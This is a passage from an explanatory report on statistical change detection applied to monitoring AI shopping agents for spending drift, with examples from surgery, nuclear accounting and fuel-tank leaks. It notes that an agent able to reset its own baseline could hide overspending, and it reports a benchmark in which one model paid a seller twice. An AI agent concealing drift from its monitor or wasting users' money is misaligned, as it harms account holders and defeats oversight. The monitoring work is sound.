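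Those results assume the user can tell exactly when each shift began. For the agent's $6 rise, the average dating error is about 300 purchases, so a household couldn't cleanly separate the shifted purchases from the ordinary ones. A recorded approval gives an exact date for a change the household chose, but doesn't help to date one that nobody noticed.

Each reset also brings back estimation error. If the household discards the old baseline, the agent needs ten months to make 1,000 new purchases. Adjusting the old baseline may be better. For example, if the household approves faster delivery at $2 per order, it can add $2 to the mean and keep the rest of the baseline.

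A person should approve any change to the baseline, because an agent that can reset its own baseline can make any increase look normal. People can also approve too much. Three separate $2 increases may each seem reasonable, but together they add up to the $6 rise that the CUSUM was designed to detect.

### A long-term reference

A household can catch small changes that add up over time by keeping its original baseline and occasionally comparing recent spending with it. A separate chart with a moving baseline can detect sudden changes without repeated alarms about inflation.

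Helm and colleagues also recommend using more than one chart, and suggest that running a moving Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM may help. But if both charts estimate their baselines from recent data, a lasting shift will eventually become part of both baselines, which wouldn't happen with a fixed long-term reference.

If the reference contains 1,000 purchases, the difference between its mean and the mean of the latest 300 purchases, about three months' worth, has a standard error of $3.95. The $6 rise is 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence. Over a full year of 1,200 purchases, the standard error is $2.57 and the rise is 2.3 standard errors. More new purchases would help only up to a point, because the reference mean has a standard error of $1.90 however long the agent keeps shopping.

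This comparison will also include inflation and approved changes, so the household should first subtract what it can explain. If prices account for $2 of a $6 rise and an approved delivery upgrade for another $2, $2 is left to investigate. Even after a year, a difference that small could be due to chance, but the household may be able to trace it using itemised receipts.

If the agent was already overspending during the period used to set a long-term reference, that overspending becomes part of what counts as normal. The household's purchases from before it had the agent may be a better starting point, as long as the household was buying similar things then.

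## Monitoring many agents and spending categories at once

A household sees only its own agent's purchases, but the agent's operator may see every customer's. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of the illustrative shopping agent, and a model update raises their average purchase from $40 to $46. Each household's CUSUM takes about 605 purchases, or six months, to detect the rise. A CUSUM on all the purchases combined also takes about 605, but the 1,000 agents make that many in four and a half hours.

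That thousandfold gain comes with a false alarm every 10,000 purchases, or every three days for the fleet. An operator who wants a false alarm only once in eight years, as in a single household, needs an interval of 10 million purchases between false alarms. Detection then takes about 1,960 purchases, or 14 hours, which is still 300 times as fast as for one household. By then the update has cost each customer about $12, far too little for any to notice. If the agents have different baselines, the operator can standardise each purchase with its own agent's mean and standard deviation before combining them.

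If only one agent drifts, a larger fleet makes detection harder. With a false-alarm interval of 10,000 purchases on each agent's chart, 1,000 charts produce about ten false alarms a month. Reducing that to one every eight years requires an interval of 10 million purchases on each chart. The delay in detecting the drift then rises from about 605 of the agent's own purchases to about 1,960, or 20 months, and the household's loss rises from $3,600 to almost $12,000.

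The next table compares the two approaches when each gives one false alarm in eight years. The delays come from the continuous-path model behind Siegmund's formula, and the combined chart is tuned to the rise in the fleet's average.

| Agents that shift, out of 1,000 | Delay, one chart of all purchases | Delay to the first true alarm, separate charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 14 hours | 5 months |
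| 100 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 10 | 24 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 82 months | 20 months |

The combined chart quickly gets worse as fewer agents shift, because the unshifted agents dilute the rise. If 100 agents shift, the fleet's average goes up by only 60 cents, and the evidence per purchase falls to a hundredth of what it was. The two approaches are about equally fast when 25 agents shift.

### When an unknown fraction of agents shifts

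An operator rarely knows in advance how many agents a problem will affect. Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed running a CUSUM on each stream and raising an alarm when the sum of the CUSUM values passes a limit. Mei proved that this asymptotically minimises the detection delay for every combination of affected streams, assuming that the streams are independent and that the distributions before and after the shift are known.

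Each CUSUM keeps its own estimate of when the shift began, so the streams don't have to shift at the same time. That would suit an update that reaches customers over several weeks. But the total also includes random variation from every unaffected stream. With 100 streams and CUSUMs tuned for δ = 1, the total averages about 54 when nothing has changed. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) sets the limit at 88.66 for a false-alarm interval of 5,000 time steps, with one observation per stream at each step. A rule that uses only the largest of the 100 CUSUMs needs a limit of 11.27.

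Liu and colleagues reduce this noise by ignoring weak evidence. In one version, they subtract 4.6 from each stream's CUSUM, count any negative result as zero, and add up the rest. When nothing has changed, on average at most 1% of the streams contribute to the total at any time.

Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, use a smoother version of the same idea. Their mixture procedure assumes that each stream has a probability p₀ of being affected. For a given start date, it calculates the evidence g for a shift in each stream, using the size of shift that fits best, and adds up

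ln(1 − p₀ + p₀eᵍ)

over all streams. It then takes the start date with the largest total. With p₀ = 0.1, a stream with evidence of 1 contributes only 0.16, while one with evidence of 10 contributes 7.7. The procedure assumes independent normal observations with a known baseline, and that all affected streams shift at once. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, extend it to ramps.

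The table shows average delays in simulations with 100 streams, a shift of δ = 1 and a false-alarm interval of 5,000 steps. The last column comes from Xie and Siegmund, and the other columns come from Liu and colleagues.

| Streams that shift, out of 100 | Largest CUSUM | Sum of CUSUMs | Sum with 4.6 subtracted from each | Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23.3 | 52.1 | 25.2 | 31.6 |
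| 3 | 16.3 | 21.8 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The plain sum is the slowest when one stream shifts and among the fastest when all of them do. The mixture is competitive in almost every row, even though the other methods are given the size of the shift in advance. Both studies simulated the sum of CUSUMs, and Xie and Siegmund's delays were about one step longer than those of Liu and colleagues, so small differences between the studies mean little.

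For a fleet of 100 shopping agents, these delays can be read as months, because a rise of $6 per purchase adds $600, or one standard deviation, to an agent's monthly total. The mixture would take about seven months to detect a shift in ten agents and 32 months to detect one in a single agent. These figures assume an average of 5,000 months, or more than 400 years, between false alarms. A real operator would accept more frequent false alarms, which would shorten the delays.

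The user still has to choose p₀, though a moderately wrong choice does little harm. Xie and Siegmund also ran two mixtures at once, with p₀ at 0.02 and 0.33, on 400 streams. When two streams shifted by δ = 1, the pair took 22.9 steps to detect the change, compared with 27.1 for a single mixture with p₀ = 0.1. When 160 streams shifted by δ = 0.2, the pair took 12.3 steps and the single mixture took 14.4.

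Estimating a separate shift for every stream has a cost that grows with the number of streams. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a lower bound on the evidence a detector must collect in the worst case. For K streams with unknown shifts, its main terms are

ln(ARL0) + (K/2) ln(ln(ARL0))

With a false-alarm interval of 10,000 and 100 streams, the first term is 9.2 and the second is 111. The bound is asymptotic, so these numbers only indicate scale. If an update raises every agent's spending by the same amount, there is only one size to estimate, which removes most of the second term. If the shifts differ but are small and widespread, Halme and Koivunen recommend the James–Stein estimator, which reduces the overall error by pulling all the estimates towards zero.

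### Finding out which agents shifted

An alarm for the whole fleet is enough to justify reversing an update, but to refund customers or repair individual agents, the operator also has to know which agents shifted. The usual measure of error in identifying them is the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of flagged agents that haven't shifted. Ten false alarms a month are tolerable if there are also 300 genuine alarms, but not if there is only one genuine alarm.

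*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that controlling the false discovery rate conflicts with the usual false-alarm interval. Any monitor with a finite interval eventually raises an alarm even if no stream ever shifts. Acting on that first alarm then results in a false discovery rate of 100%, however long it took to arrive.

Controlling the rate at fixed times doesn't protect a user who stops at the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested a 2013 method by Axel Gandy and F. Lau that keeps the rate below 5% at any time chosen in advance. In simulations with 100 unshifted streams, 91% of runs produced a false report within 400 observations when the user stopped at the first alarm.

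Their own solution allows the error to grow with the expected length of monitoring. A user who wants a false discovery rate of at most 5% over 400 observations sets α = 0.05/400. Each stream has an e-detector, such as a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and the rule, called e-d-BH, finds the largest number r for which at least r streams have a value of

K/(αr)

or more, where K is the number of streams. It then flags the r streams with the highest values. With 100 streams, flagging only one requires a value of 800,000, but flagging 50 requires only 16,000 each. Strong evidence in many streams therefore makes it easier to include others.

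The next table gives their results for 100 independent streams and shifts of δ = 0.5. The Bonferroni version requires 800,000 for every stream. SHEREF comes from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025). The paper's wider framework also handles streams that join or leave, as customers' agents would.

| Rule | Chance of any false alarm in 400 observations, with no shifts | Delay to flag 80% of 10 shifted streams | Delay to flag 80% of 50 shifted streams |
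| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate charts, no adjustment for the number of streams | 97% | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77.1 | 68.3 |

SHEREF is faster than e-d-BH partly because its guarantee covers only times fixed in advance. For the shopping agents, one observation with δ = 0.5 corresponds to the total of 25 purchases, so the 76.9 observations that e-d-BH needs are about 1,900 purchases per agent.

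Identifying which agents have shifted is slow because evidence from one agent can't prove that another has shifted. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove a lower bound on the resulting delay. Even if 999 agents have clearly shifted, the last one may not have, and a rule that must also work in that case needs evidence from that agent's own purchases. It makes sense to act on the fleet alarm first and identify individual agents later.

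Some checks, such as reading itemised receipts, take too much work to run on every agent. Halme and Koivunen describe a scanning rule for an observer who can watch only one stream at a time. The observer follows one agent until its CUSUM either crosses its alarm threshold or falls to zero. If it falls to zero, the observer moves to the next agent. Several versions of this rule are asymptotically optimal.

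### Shocks that affect every agent

Combining streams works well in these calculations because independent variation averages out. *Adaptive Change Point Monitoring for High-Dimensional Data* (2021) notes that the methods of Mei and of Xie and Siegmund both assume independence between streams, which may not hold in practice. Shopping agents face the same holidays and price changes, and often buy from the same shops.

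Suppose shared conditions move every agent's average purchase up or down by the same random amount each month, with a standard deviation of $1. This hardly matters for a single agent, because its monthly average already has a standard deviation of $6. For the fleet of 1,000 agents, the average of 100,000 independent purchases would have a standard deviation of only $0.19, but the shared shocks raise it to $1.02. The fleet then provides about as much information as 36 independent agents, and adding more agents could never raise that number above 37.

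The $6 rise is still almost six standard deviations of the fleet's monthly average, so it remains easy to detect. The 60-cent rise from a shift in 100 agents is now only 0.6 standard deviations, down from 3.2. If the operator overlooks the shared shocks and sets three-standard-deviation limits at $0.57 on either side of the mean, the chart will give a false alarm in more than half of months.

Wu and Wu (2022), in *Sequential Detection of Common Change in High-dimensional Data Stream with Cross-Sectional Dependence*, simulated an EWMA chart monitoring ten streams with correlations of up to 0.5. Treating the streams as independent made false alarms much more frequent but barely changed the detection delay. Including the correlation in the chart restored the interval between false alarms, but the delay grew as the correlation increased.

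Correlation can also make a shift in a single stream easier to detect, because the other streams help predict that stream's expected value. With ten equally variable streams and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, a shift in one stream provides 1.8 times as much evidence as it would if the streams were independent. An equal shift in all ten looks like ordinary shared variation, so it provides only 1.8 times as much evidence as a shift in one independent stream, compared with ten times if all ten were independent. *Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data* (Tveten, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2020) illustrates the first effect with ten simulated series at the same correlation. Its method found two temporary shifts that affected only one or two series, but missed both when it ignored the correlation.

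An operator can subtract the fleet's average from each agent's spending before charting it. Liu and colleagues suggest a more general method, modeling the streams jointly and monitoring the prediction errors. But subtracting the fleet's average also removes any shift that all the agents share, including the effect of a bad update, so the operator needs a separate chart for the fleet as a whole. That chart will also react to price rises.

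A lasting price rise looks the same as a shift caused by the agents, but a staged update can separate the two. Suppose the operator gives the update to 500 randomly chosen agents and leaves the other 500 unchanged for a month. Higher prices affect both groups about equally, so they mostly cancel out in the difference between the group averages. That difference has a standard error of $0.38, so a $6 rise caused by the update would be obvious. The comparison would not detect a fault already present in both groups.

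### Shifts in what an agent buys

An agent can also change what it buys, or from whom, without spending more. A chart of each category's or vendor's share of spending can detect this change, which won't appear in a chart of total spending.

Wang and Xie define CUSUM for any two known distributions, so the data can be categories instead of amounts. Let p be the usual share of purchases that go to a category and q its share after the shift. Each purchase in that category adds ln(q/p) to the sum:

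S = max(0, S + ln(q/p))

Purchases in categories that gain share raise the sum, and purchases in categories that lose share lower it.

Suppose one product's share of an agent's purchases in some category rises from 25% to 45%, figures from a study of AI shopping agents. Each purchase of that product adds ln(0.45/0.25), or 0.588, to the sum, and each purchase of any other product adds ln(0.55/0.75), or −0.310. If the agent buys the product, then another one, then the product twice more, the sum is 0.59, then 0.28, 0.87 and 1.45.

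The average evidence per purchase after the shift is

D = 0.45 × 0.588 − 0.55 × 0.310 = 0.094

With a false-alarm interval of 10,000 purchases, Lorden's rule gives a delay of 9.21/0.094, or about 100 purchases. The rule overstates the delay here too, and an approximation like Siegmund's gives about 60 purchases. Either way, the chart would detect this change much sooner than the $6 rise in the average purchase.

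If the share rises only from 25% to 27%, the evidence per purchase is 0.00105, about 90 times less. Lorden's rule then gives 8,800 purchases, and the more accurate approximation gives about 1,600, or about 16 months for an agent that makes 100 purchases a month in this category. As with amounts, the evidence is roughly proportional to the square of the change.

The same change in percentage points is easier to detect when the original share is small. A rise from 2% to 10% in purchases from unfamiliar sellers provides an average of 0.084 nats of evidence per purchase, nearly as much as the rise from 25% to 45%. The baseline share for new sellers shouldn't be zero, though, because ln(q/p) would be infinite and the first purchase from any new shop would trigger an alarm. Putting all new sellers in one category with a small baseline share is safer.

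The way the categories are grouped also matters. Suppose an agent usually splits its orders 70/20/10 among three suppliers, and the split becomes 60/20/20.

| What the chart distinguishes | Evidence per purchase | Delay by Lorden's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three suppliers | 0.046 | 200 |
| Third supplier or not | 0.044 | 207 |
| First supplier or not | 0.023 | 408 |

A chart that records only whether each order goes to the main supplier discards half the evidence. The third supplier's share doubles, which is much more noticeable than the main supplier's drop from 70% to 60%.

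If nobody knows which product will gain, the household can run a separate chart for each one, but then it needs stricter limits, as an operator with many agents does. With 20 products, keeping the overall false-alarm interval at 10,000 purchases requires an interval of about 200,000 purchases for each chart. This increases the delay in detecting the rise from 25% to 45% from about 60 purchases to 93.

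Combining agents also helps with shares. If the share rises from 25% to 27% for all 1,000 agents, and each makes 100 purchases a month in the category, the operator can detect the change after about 7,900 purchases, or two and a half days, with one false alarm in eight years. But when a product goes out of stock, its competitors' shares will also rise for every agent at once, so the operator should check availability and promotions before attributing the change to the agents.

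## How slow shifts were detected in medicine, nuclear accounting and fuel storage

Most of the detection delays given so far come from calculations or simulations. In medicine, nuclear accounting and fuel storage, people have applied the same kinds of tests to real records, where a missed shift could mean deaths, missing plutonium or polluted groundwater.

### Heart surgery at Bristol and the patients of Harold Shipman

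A raw death rate is a poor measure of a surgeon, because those who take the sickest patients lose more of them. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted CUSUM to this problem by scoring each result against the patient's own risk of death. For a chart that looks for an R-fold rise in the odds of death, *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* gives the scores as

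death: ln(R/(1 − p + Rp))

survival: ln(1/(1 − p + Rp))

where p is the patient's predicted chance of dying. With R = 2, the death of a patient with a 2% risk adds 0.67 to the sum, and that patient's survival would have subtracted 0.02. At a 40% risk, a death adds only 0.36 and a survival subtracts 0.34.

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to three sets of old records. The first covered heart surgery on babies under a year old at Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. The second covered patients aged 65 and over who were treated by Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner (GP) who murdered patients for more than 20 years. The third covered adults operated on by a team of heart surgeons in London, and the team's results showed no significant deviation.

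At Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm after publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, four years before the records end. The date presumably depended on the register because a risk-adjusted test needs an expected death rate from other hospitals.

Monitoring could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group rather than on the test. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, put the earlier date at the end of 1985, 13 years before the police arrested him. By then he had killed about 64 of the 260 patients whom a public inquiry later listed as confirmed or probable victims. An alarm in 1997 would have preceded the arrest by only a year.

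Hindsight makes both results look better than they are. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied alarm limits they call reasonable to cases whose outcomes they already knew. Spiegelhalter and Best call the 1985 alarm only theoretical, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual GPs. Shipman's own history could not have supplied a clean baseline either, since he began killing in 1975. Similarly, an agent that has overspent since its first day has no clean baseline in its own history.

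Shipman's shift was also much larger, per observation, than the illustrative shopping agent's. Plus Magazine's *Could maths have caught Shipman* reports that in the early 1990s he had about ten more deaths a year than expected, a shift of 1.7 standard deviations in the annual figure. By 1998 he had nearly 40 excess deaths, a shift of 6.6. But a doctor's chart gets only one such figure a year, while the agent makes 1,200 purchases in that time. The agent's $6 rise is only 0.1 standard deviations per purchase, but it comes to 3.5 in the yearly total, which makes it easier to detect on that scale than Shipman's killings in the early 1990s.

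### Innocent doctors and hospital alerts

The inquiry also asked whether monitoring every GP would work. Researchers at Imperial College London ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 GPs, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs, even after adjustment for patients' ages, and the records contained little other information that could explain the differences. The researchers therefore set the charts to treat more variation as normal, which prevents some false alarms but makes real shifts harder to detect.

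Spiegelhalter and Best show the charts of 12 GPs who crossed the alarm limit, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) reports 33 alarms among the same 1,009 GPs, using a limit designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations. England and Wales had at least 27,000 GPs, so similar rates would have put between 320 and 880 doctors under suspicion.

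A GP who looks after several care homes really does have a high death rate, so raising the limit would not have solved the problem, and more data would only make the alarm more certain. The remedy is a better expected value, such as one that accounts for care homes. For the agent, this would be a prediction based on the household's shopping list and current prices.

Hospital monitoring in England began in 2007 and involved far more charts. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) describe how the regulator's system could run nearly 200,000 CUSUMs at once, covering about 1,200 groups of patients at each of 160 hospital organisations. They preferred to control the false discovery rate, but this made the limits change with the data, which was difficult to justify to the public. The limits usually ended up near a probability of 0.001,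 so the regulator fixed them there.

From August 2007 to July 2008, the regulator handled 85 alerts. It checked for errors in the records and unusual mixes of patients, then took up 42 of the alerts with the hospitals. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital organisation that had been triggering alerts since mid-2007, repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths. Because innocent explanations are common, a hospital with a real problem can plausibly offer one.

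Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, followed up alerts from a similar system at Imperial College. The system covers 122 diagnoses and procedures, and each alarm limit is set so that the probability of a chance alarm is 0.1% over 12 months. With about 154 hospital organisations, that makes about 18,800 charts and about 19 chance alarms a year. The system produced about 90 alerts a year, so roughly a fifth of them could be due to chance, if the risk model is right.

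Of 154 alerts that the regulator pursued, 69% led the hospitals' own reviews to find care that could be improved, and in 25% the hospital thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. In 13%, the hospital found nothing to improve or blamed only its mix of patients. These figures probably overstate how well the charts detected poor care, because Cecil and colleagues had no comparison group. A typical review covered 24 patients, and a close reading of 24 files at any hospital might well find something to improve. Repeated alerts for the same condition were not stronger evidence of poor care, since reviews found problems in 52% of them, compared with 75% of single alerts.

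The median time from crossing the limit to sending the letter was 15 weeks, and a review of case notes typically took a year. If a household took 15 weeks to act on an alarm, the agent would make about 345 more purchases and overspend by another $2,100, more than half the average loss before the CUSUM signals.

### Missing nuclear material

Plants that process plutonium or uranium regularly check their stocks against their records. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

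MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that measured material unaccounted for (MUF) is never zero, even when nothing is missing, because every measurement contains some error. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual alarm, which sounds when MUF exceeds two to three standard deviations of its measurement error. Over a year with 12 independent balances, a limit of two standard deviations gives a 24% chance of at least one false alarm, and a limit of three gives 1.6%.

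Nuclear accountants know that the baseline mean is zero because matter is conserved. A household has to estimate its baseline from past data, as with the agent's $40. It can reconcile its card statement to the cent, but the statement will balance whether the agent bought the cheap coffee or the expensive one.

The errors in successive balances are correlated because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. An overestimate of that stock makes MUF too low in the first period and too high in the second. If errors in measuring stock dominate, successive balances have a correlation of −0.5. Analysts therefore usually convert the series into independent values with a standard deviation of 1 before testing it.

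They often then apply CUSUM, which they call Page's test after its inventor. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* recommends a small allowance for protracted losses, which continue over many periods, and a larger one for abrupt losses. A plant may run the test with both allowances side by side. The default allowance in Sandia's software is 0.5, which is too high for protracted losses and for the agent's $6 rise.

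Drawing up balances more often can help detect losses sooner. Avenhaus and Jaech examined this idea in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, which became a standard caution against assuming that more balances are always better. Burr and colleagues likewise find that tests of single periods lose power when a loss extends over several periods.

The household's agent makes 100 purchases a month, and its monthly total has a standard deviation of $600. Suppose it overspends by $3,600 in a year, either all in one month or at $300 a month. The table gives the chance that each of two rules raises an alarm during the year. Both rules have a 1.6% yearly chance of a false alarm.

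| Rule | $3,600 extra in one month | $300 extra in each of 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test each monthly total | 99.9% | 7% |
| Test the year's total once | 34% | 34% |

A household that checks its spending monthly will almost certainly notice an extra $3,600 in a single month, because that is six standard deviations of a monthly total. Spread over the year, the same money adds only half a standard deviation to each month. Checking the yearly total then works about five times as well because it combines all twelve months, but the household has to wait until December for a warning.

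Page's test with a small allowance is a compromise between these two rules. In *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, Markin and Shipley (1982) judged it and other sequential tests by the expected time to detect a loss and the probability of detecting an abrupt one. A single average delay would have hidden the difference between abrupt and slow losses. Burr and colleagues suggest evaluating the data every day or every ten days but making the formal decision once a year, when many plants partly shut down and clean out their equipment, making the material easier to measure.

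### Leaks from underground fuel tanks

The owner of an underground fuel tank can measure the fuel level each day and compare it with the level expected from deliveries and sales. The two rarely agree exactly, because fuel expands in warm weather, meters are slightly off and deliveries come up short. The US rules in eCFR's *Methods of release detection for tanks* require this method, called inventory control, to detect a monthly loss of 1% of the fuel passing through the tank plus 130 gallons. If 50,000 gallons pass through the tank in a month, that is 630 gallons.

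Statistical inventory reconciliation uses much the same records, but a specialist firm first estimates the other sources of discrepancy and then calculates a leak rate. The method has to detect a leak of 0.2 gallons an hour, or about 150 gallons in 30 days. For the same tank, this is about a quarter of the loss allowed under basic inventory control and 0.3% of sales.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also sets the error rates. According to its *Standard Test Procedures For Evaluating Release Detection Methods* (2019), a monthly test must detect a leak of 0.2 gallons an hour with at least 95% probability and give a false alarm for at most 5% of tight tanks. The 95% is the test's power, which designers of medical and nuclear charts often choose themselves.

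Together, these numbers determine how accurate the leak estimate has to be. If its errors are normal with standard deviation s, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at least 1.645s above zero. Detection with 95% probability requires the leak to be another 1.645s above the threshold. The smallest detectable leak is therefore

1.645s + 1.645s = 3.29s

and the best threshold lies halfway, at 0.1 gallons an hour for a leak of 0.2. This matches the rule that the threshold may not exceed half the smallest detectable leak. It also means that s can be at most 0.061 gallons an hour, or about 44 gallons a month.

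A leak of the target size moves the estimate by 3.3 standard deviations, so one month's data are nearly always enough to detect it. Smaller leaks can go undetected for much longer. A leak of 0.05 gallons an hour has only about a 21% chance of triggering an alarm each month. The rule treats each month separately, as a monthly budget does.

EPA's procedure tests whether a firm's method meets the standard. An evaluator collects records from tanks known from other evidence not to leak. The evaluator leaves some records unchanged and simulates leaks in the others by subtracting fuel, at rates within 30% of values such as 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 gallons an hour. At most a third of the records may come from months with mild weather, since temperature is a major source of error. The firm then estimates a leak rate for each record without knowing which ones the evaluator altered. Each set of records can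 be used for only one evaluation.

The evaluation requires as few as 24 conclusive results, 12 of them from tight tanks. Twelve is far too few to measure a 5% false-alarm rate directly. A method that wrongly failed 20% of tight tanks would have a 7% chance of passing all 12. EPA instead calculates the false-alarm and detection probabilities from the spread of the errors, assuming that they follow a normal distribution. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the real false-alarm rate could be well above 5%.

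The procedure also excludes records that the firm finds too inconsistent to analyse, so the 95% applies only to tanks with usable data. In actual use, EPA considers owners out of compliance if their monthly report is inconclusive, which gives them a reason to keep better records. A spending monitor that ignored unclear months would not give anyone that incentive.

### A fuel-tank standard for purchases

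A regulator or card issuer could set a similar standard for shopping agents by stating the rise to be detected, the time allowed and both error rates. With the fuel rule's error rates and one month of data, the standard would be weak. The average of 100 purchases has a standard deviation of $6, so the smallest rise a monthly test could detect with 95% probability is 3.29 × $6, or about $20 per purchase. To detect a $6 rise, the test would need 1,082 purchases, or nearly 11 months of data. Its threshold would be $43, the same as the dividing line in the agent's CUSUM.

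CUSUM improves on this if the regulator tolerates equally frequent false alarms. A 5% chance of a false alarm each month means one every 20 months, or 2,000 purchases, on average. At that rate, a CUSUM tuned to the $6 rise signals after about 337 purchases on average. The continuous-path model behind Siegmund's formula gives a 95% chance of detection within about 780 purchases, or eight months. With one false alarm in 10,000 purchases, the average delay is again 605 purchases, but a 95% chance of detection takes about 1,320. A standard that limits the average delay is therefore much weaker than one that requires 95% detection within the same number of purchases.

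EPA's blind test would be easy to copy with purchase records, which cost little and are already digital. An evaluator could use 1,000 unaltered accounts instead of 12 tight tanks and measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The evaluator could then raise some amounts by 15%, make other purchases more frequent and introduce the increase gradually in some records. This would also show how a monitor performs with skewed amounts and busy seasons, without assuming a normal distribution.

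Accounts equivalent to a tight tank would be harder to find. An engineer can use another method to check that a tank is tight, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a household's past spending was as intended. Fuel also behaves much the same from year to year, once the analyst allows for temperature, while a household's spending may change because it has a baby or takes up an expensive hobby. A monitor that passed the test on last year's accounts might therefore give many more false alarms this year.

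A rise in household spending is also less clearly harmful than a failed tank test. A tank can fail because of a leak, a badly calibrated pump, theft or a short delivery, and the owner will want to correct any of these. A household may be happy to pay $6 more per order for better coffee, so the account holder, not the regulator, would have to decide which rises count as losses.

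## Measured drift in AI agents that buy and trade

The illustrative agent's $6 rise and $60 standard deviation are invented. Experiments on AI agents that shop and trade give some idea of how large real shifts are and whether they occur as steps or ramps.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several places where a shift can start: the prompts a system receives, the model itself, its retrieval system and tools, feedback from users, and the rules on what it refuses to do. A provider replaces a model on a particular day, which suggests a step change, while feedback can build up gradually.

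### Steps at model updates

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to study how agents choose products. In each trial, the agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and is told to pick something that would suit a typical person. The trial ends when it puts one product in the cart. For the main experiment, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges such as "Sponsored".

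Among fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. (The earlier example of a product whose share rises from 25% to 45% uses these figures.) The difference is between models rather than within one agent over time, but a household would see a step change in its purchases if its shopping service switched models.

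During the study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the release version, and Allouah and colleagues reran some of the experiments with the same products. The Fitbit Versa's share fell by 25.1 percentage points, Kenmore's by 25.6 and the MROCO mousepad's by 16.5. A different desk lamp and a different toilet paper became the most popular. A product's odds of selection were 7% lower in the top row than in the bottom row with the preview version, and 80% higher with the release version.

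A chart of product shares would detect changes this large fairly quickly. Ram and Ramdas's minimum for the evidence per purchase also applies to shares, if each purchase is recorded as 1 when the agent picks the product and 0 otherwise. A fall of 25.1 points provides at least 2 × 0.251², or 0.126, units of evidence per purchase, whatever the original share. With a false-alarm interval of 10,000 purchases, Lorden's rule gives a delay of at most about 73 purchases.

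No household buys 73 fitness watches, so only an operator with many customers could detect that change. If 1,000 households each bought a staple such as toilet paper once a month, they would make 73 purchases in a little over two days.

ACES does not show whether the update made shopping more expensive, because Allouah and colleagues report shares, not the average price paid. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) comes closer to measuring spending. Twelve models used real digital dollars to buy financial data from simulated sellers in 80 payment tasks and from live sources for 76 research questions. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway that connected the models.

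Two of the twelve were successive versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Average spending on data rose from 0.31 cents per research question with version 5.1 to 0.68 cents with version 5.2. The research score also rose, from 63 to 74 out of 100, and the rate of payment and budget errors fell from 5% to zero. It would be reasonable for a monitor to flag the increase in spending, though the account holder might approve it given the better results.

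The standardised shift depends on how much spending varied between questions, which Chen and colleagues do not report. But if no question had a budget above six cents, the largest figure they mention, the standard deviation for the older version was at most 1.33 cents. It would be that high only if every question cost either nothing or six cents. The rise is then at least 0.28 standard deviations of one question's spending, and a properly tuned CUSUM would take roughly 130 questions or fewer to detect it.

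Some faults don't raise spending. In one task, a seller asked for a second payment for a data sheet that the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again and spent 1.3 cents in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the sheet from another seller and spent 2.2 cents. Across the whole benchmark, Sonnet paid twice in all nine such cases and Opus in none. Switching from Opus to Sonnet would therefore introduce double payments but lower the total bill in this task.

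### What a known date is worth

An update log can show the exact day of a step change, which spending data alone can't do for a $6 rise. The operator can also use the log to decide when to restart the CUSUM with a head start.

For the illustrative agent, giving the sum a head start of half its limit cuts the average delay from 605 purchases to about 377 if the step arrives with the update. The 377 figure comes from the continuous-path model behind Siegmund's formula. If the update changed nothing, the sum still has a 12% chance of reaching the limit before it falls back to zero. An operator who used the head start after every update would investigate about one extra false alarm for every eight such updates.

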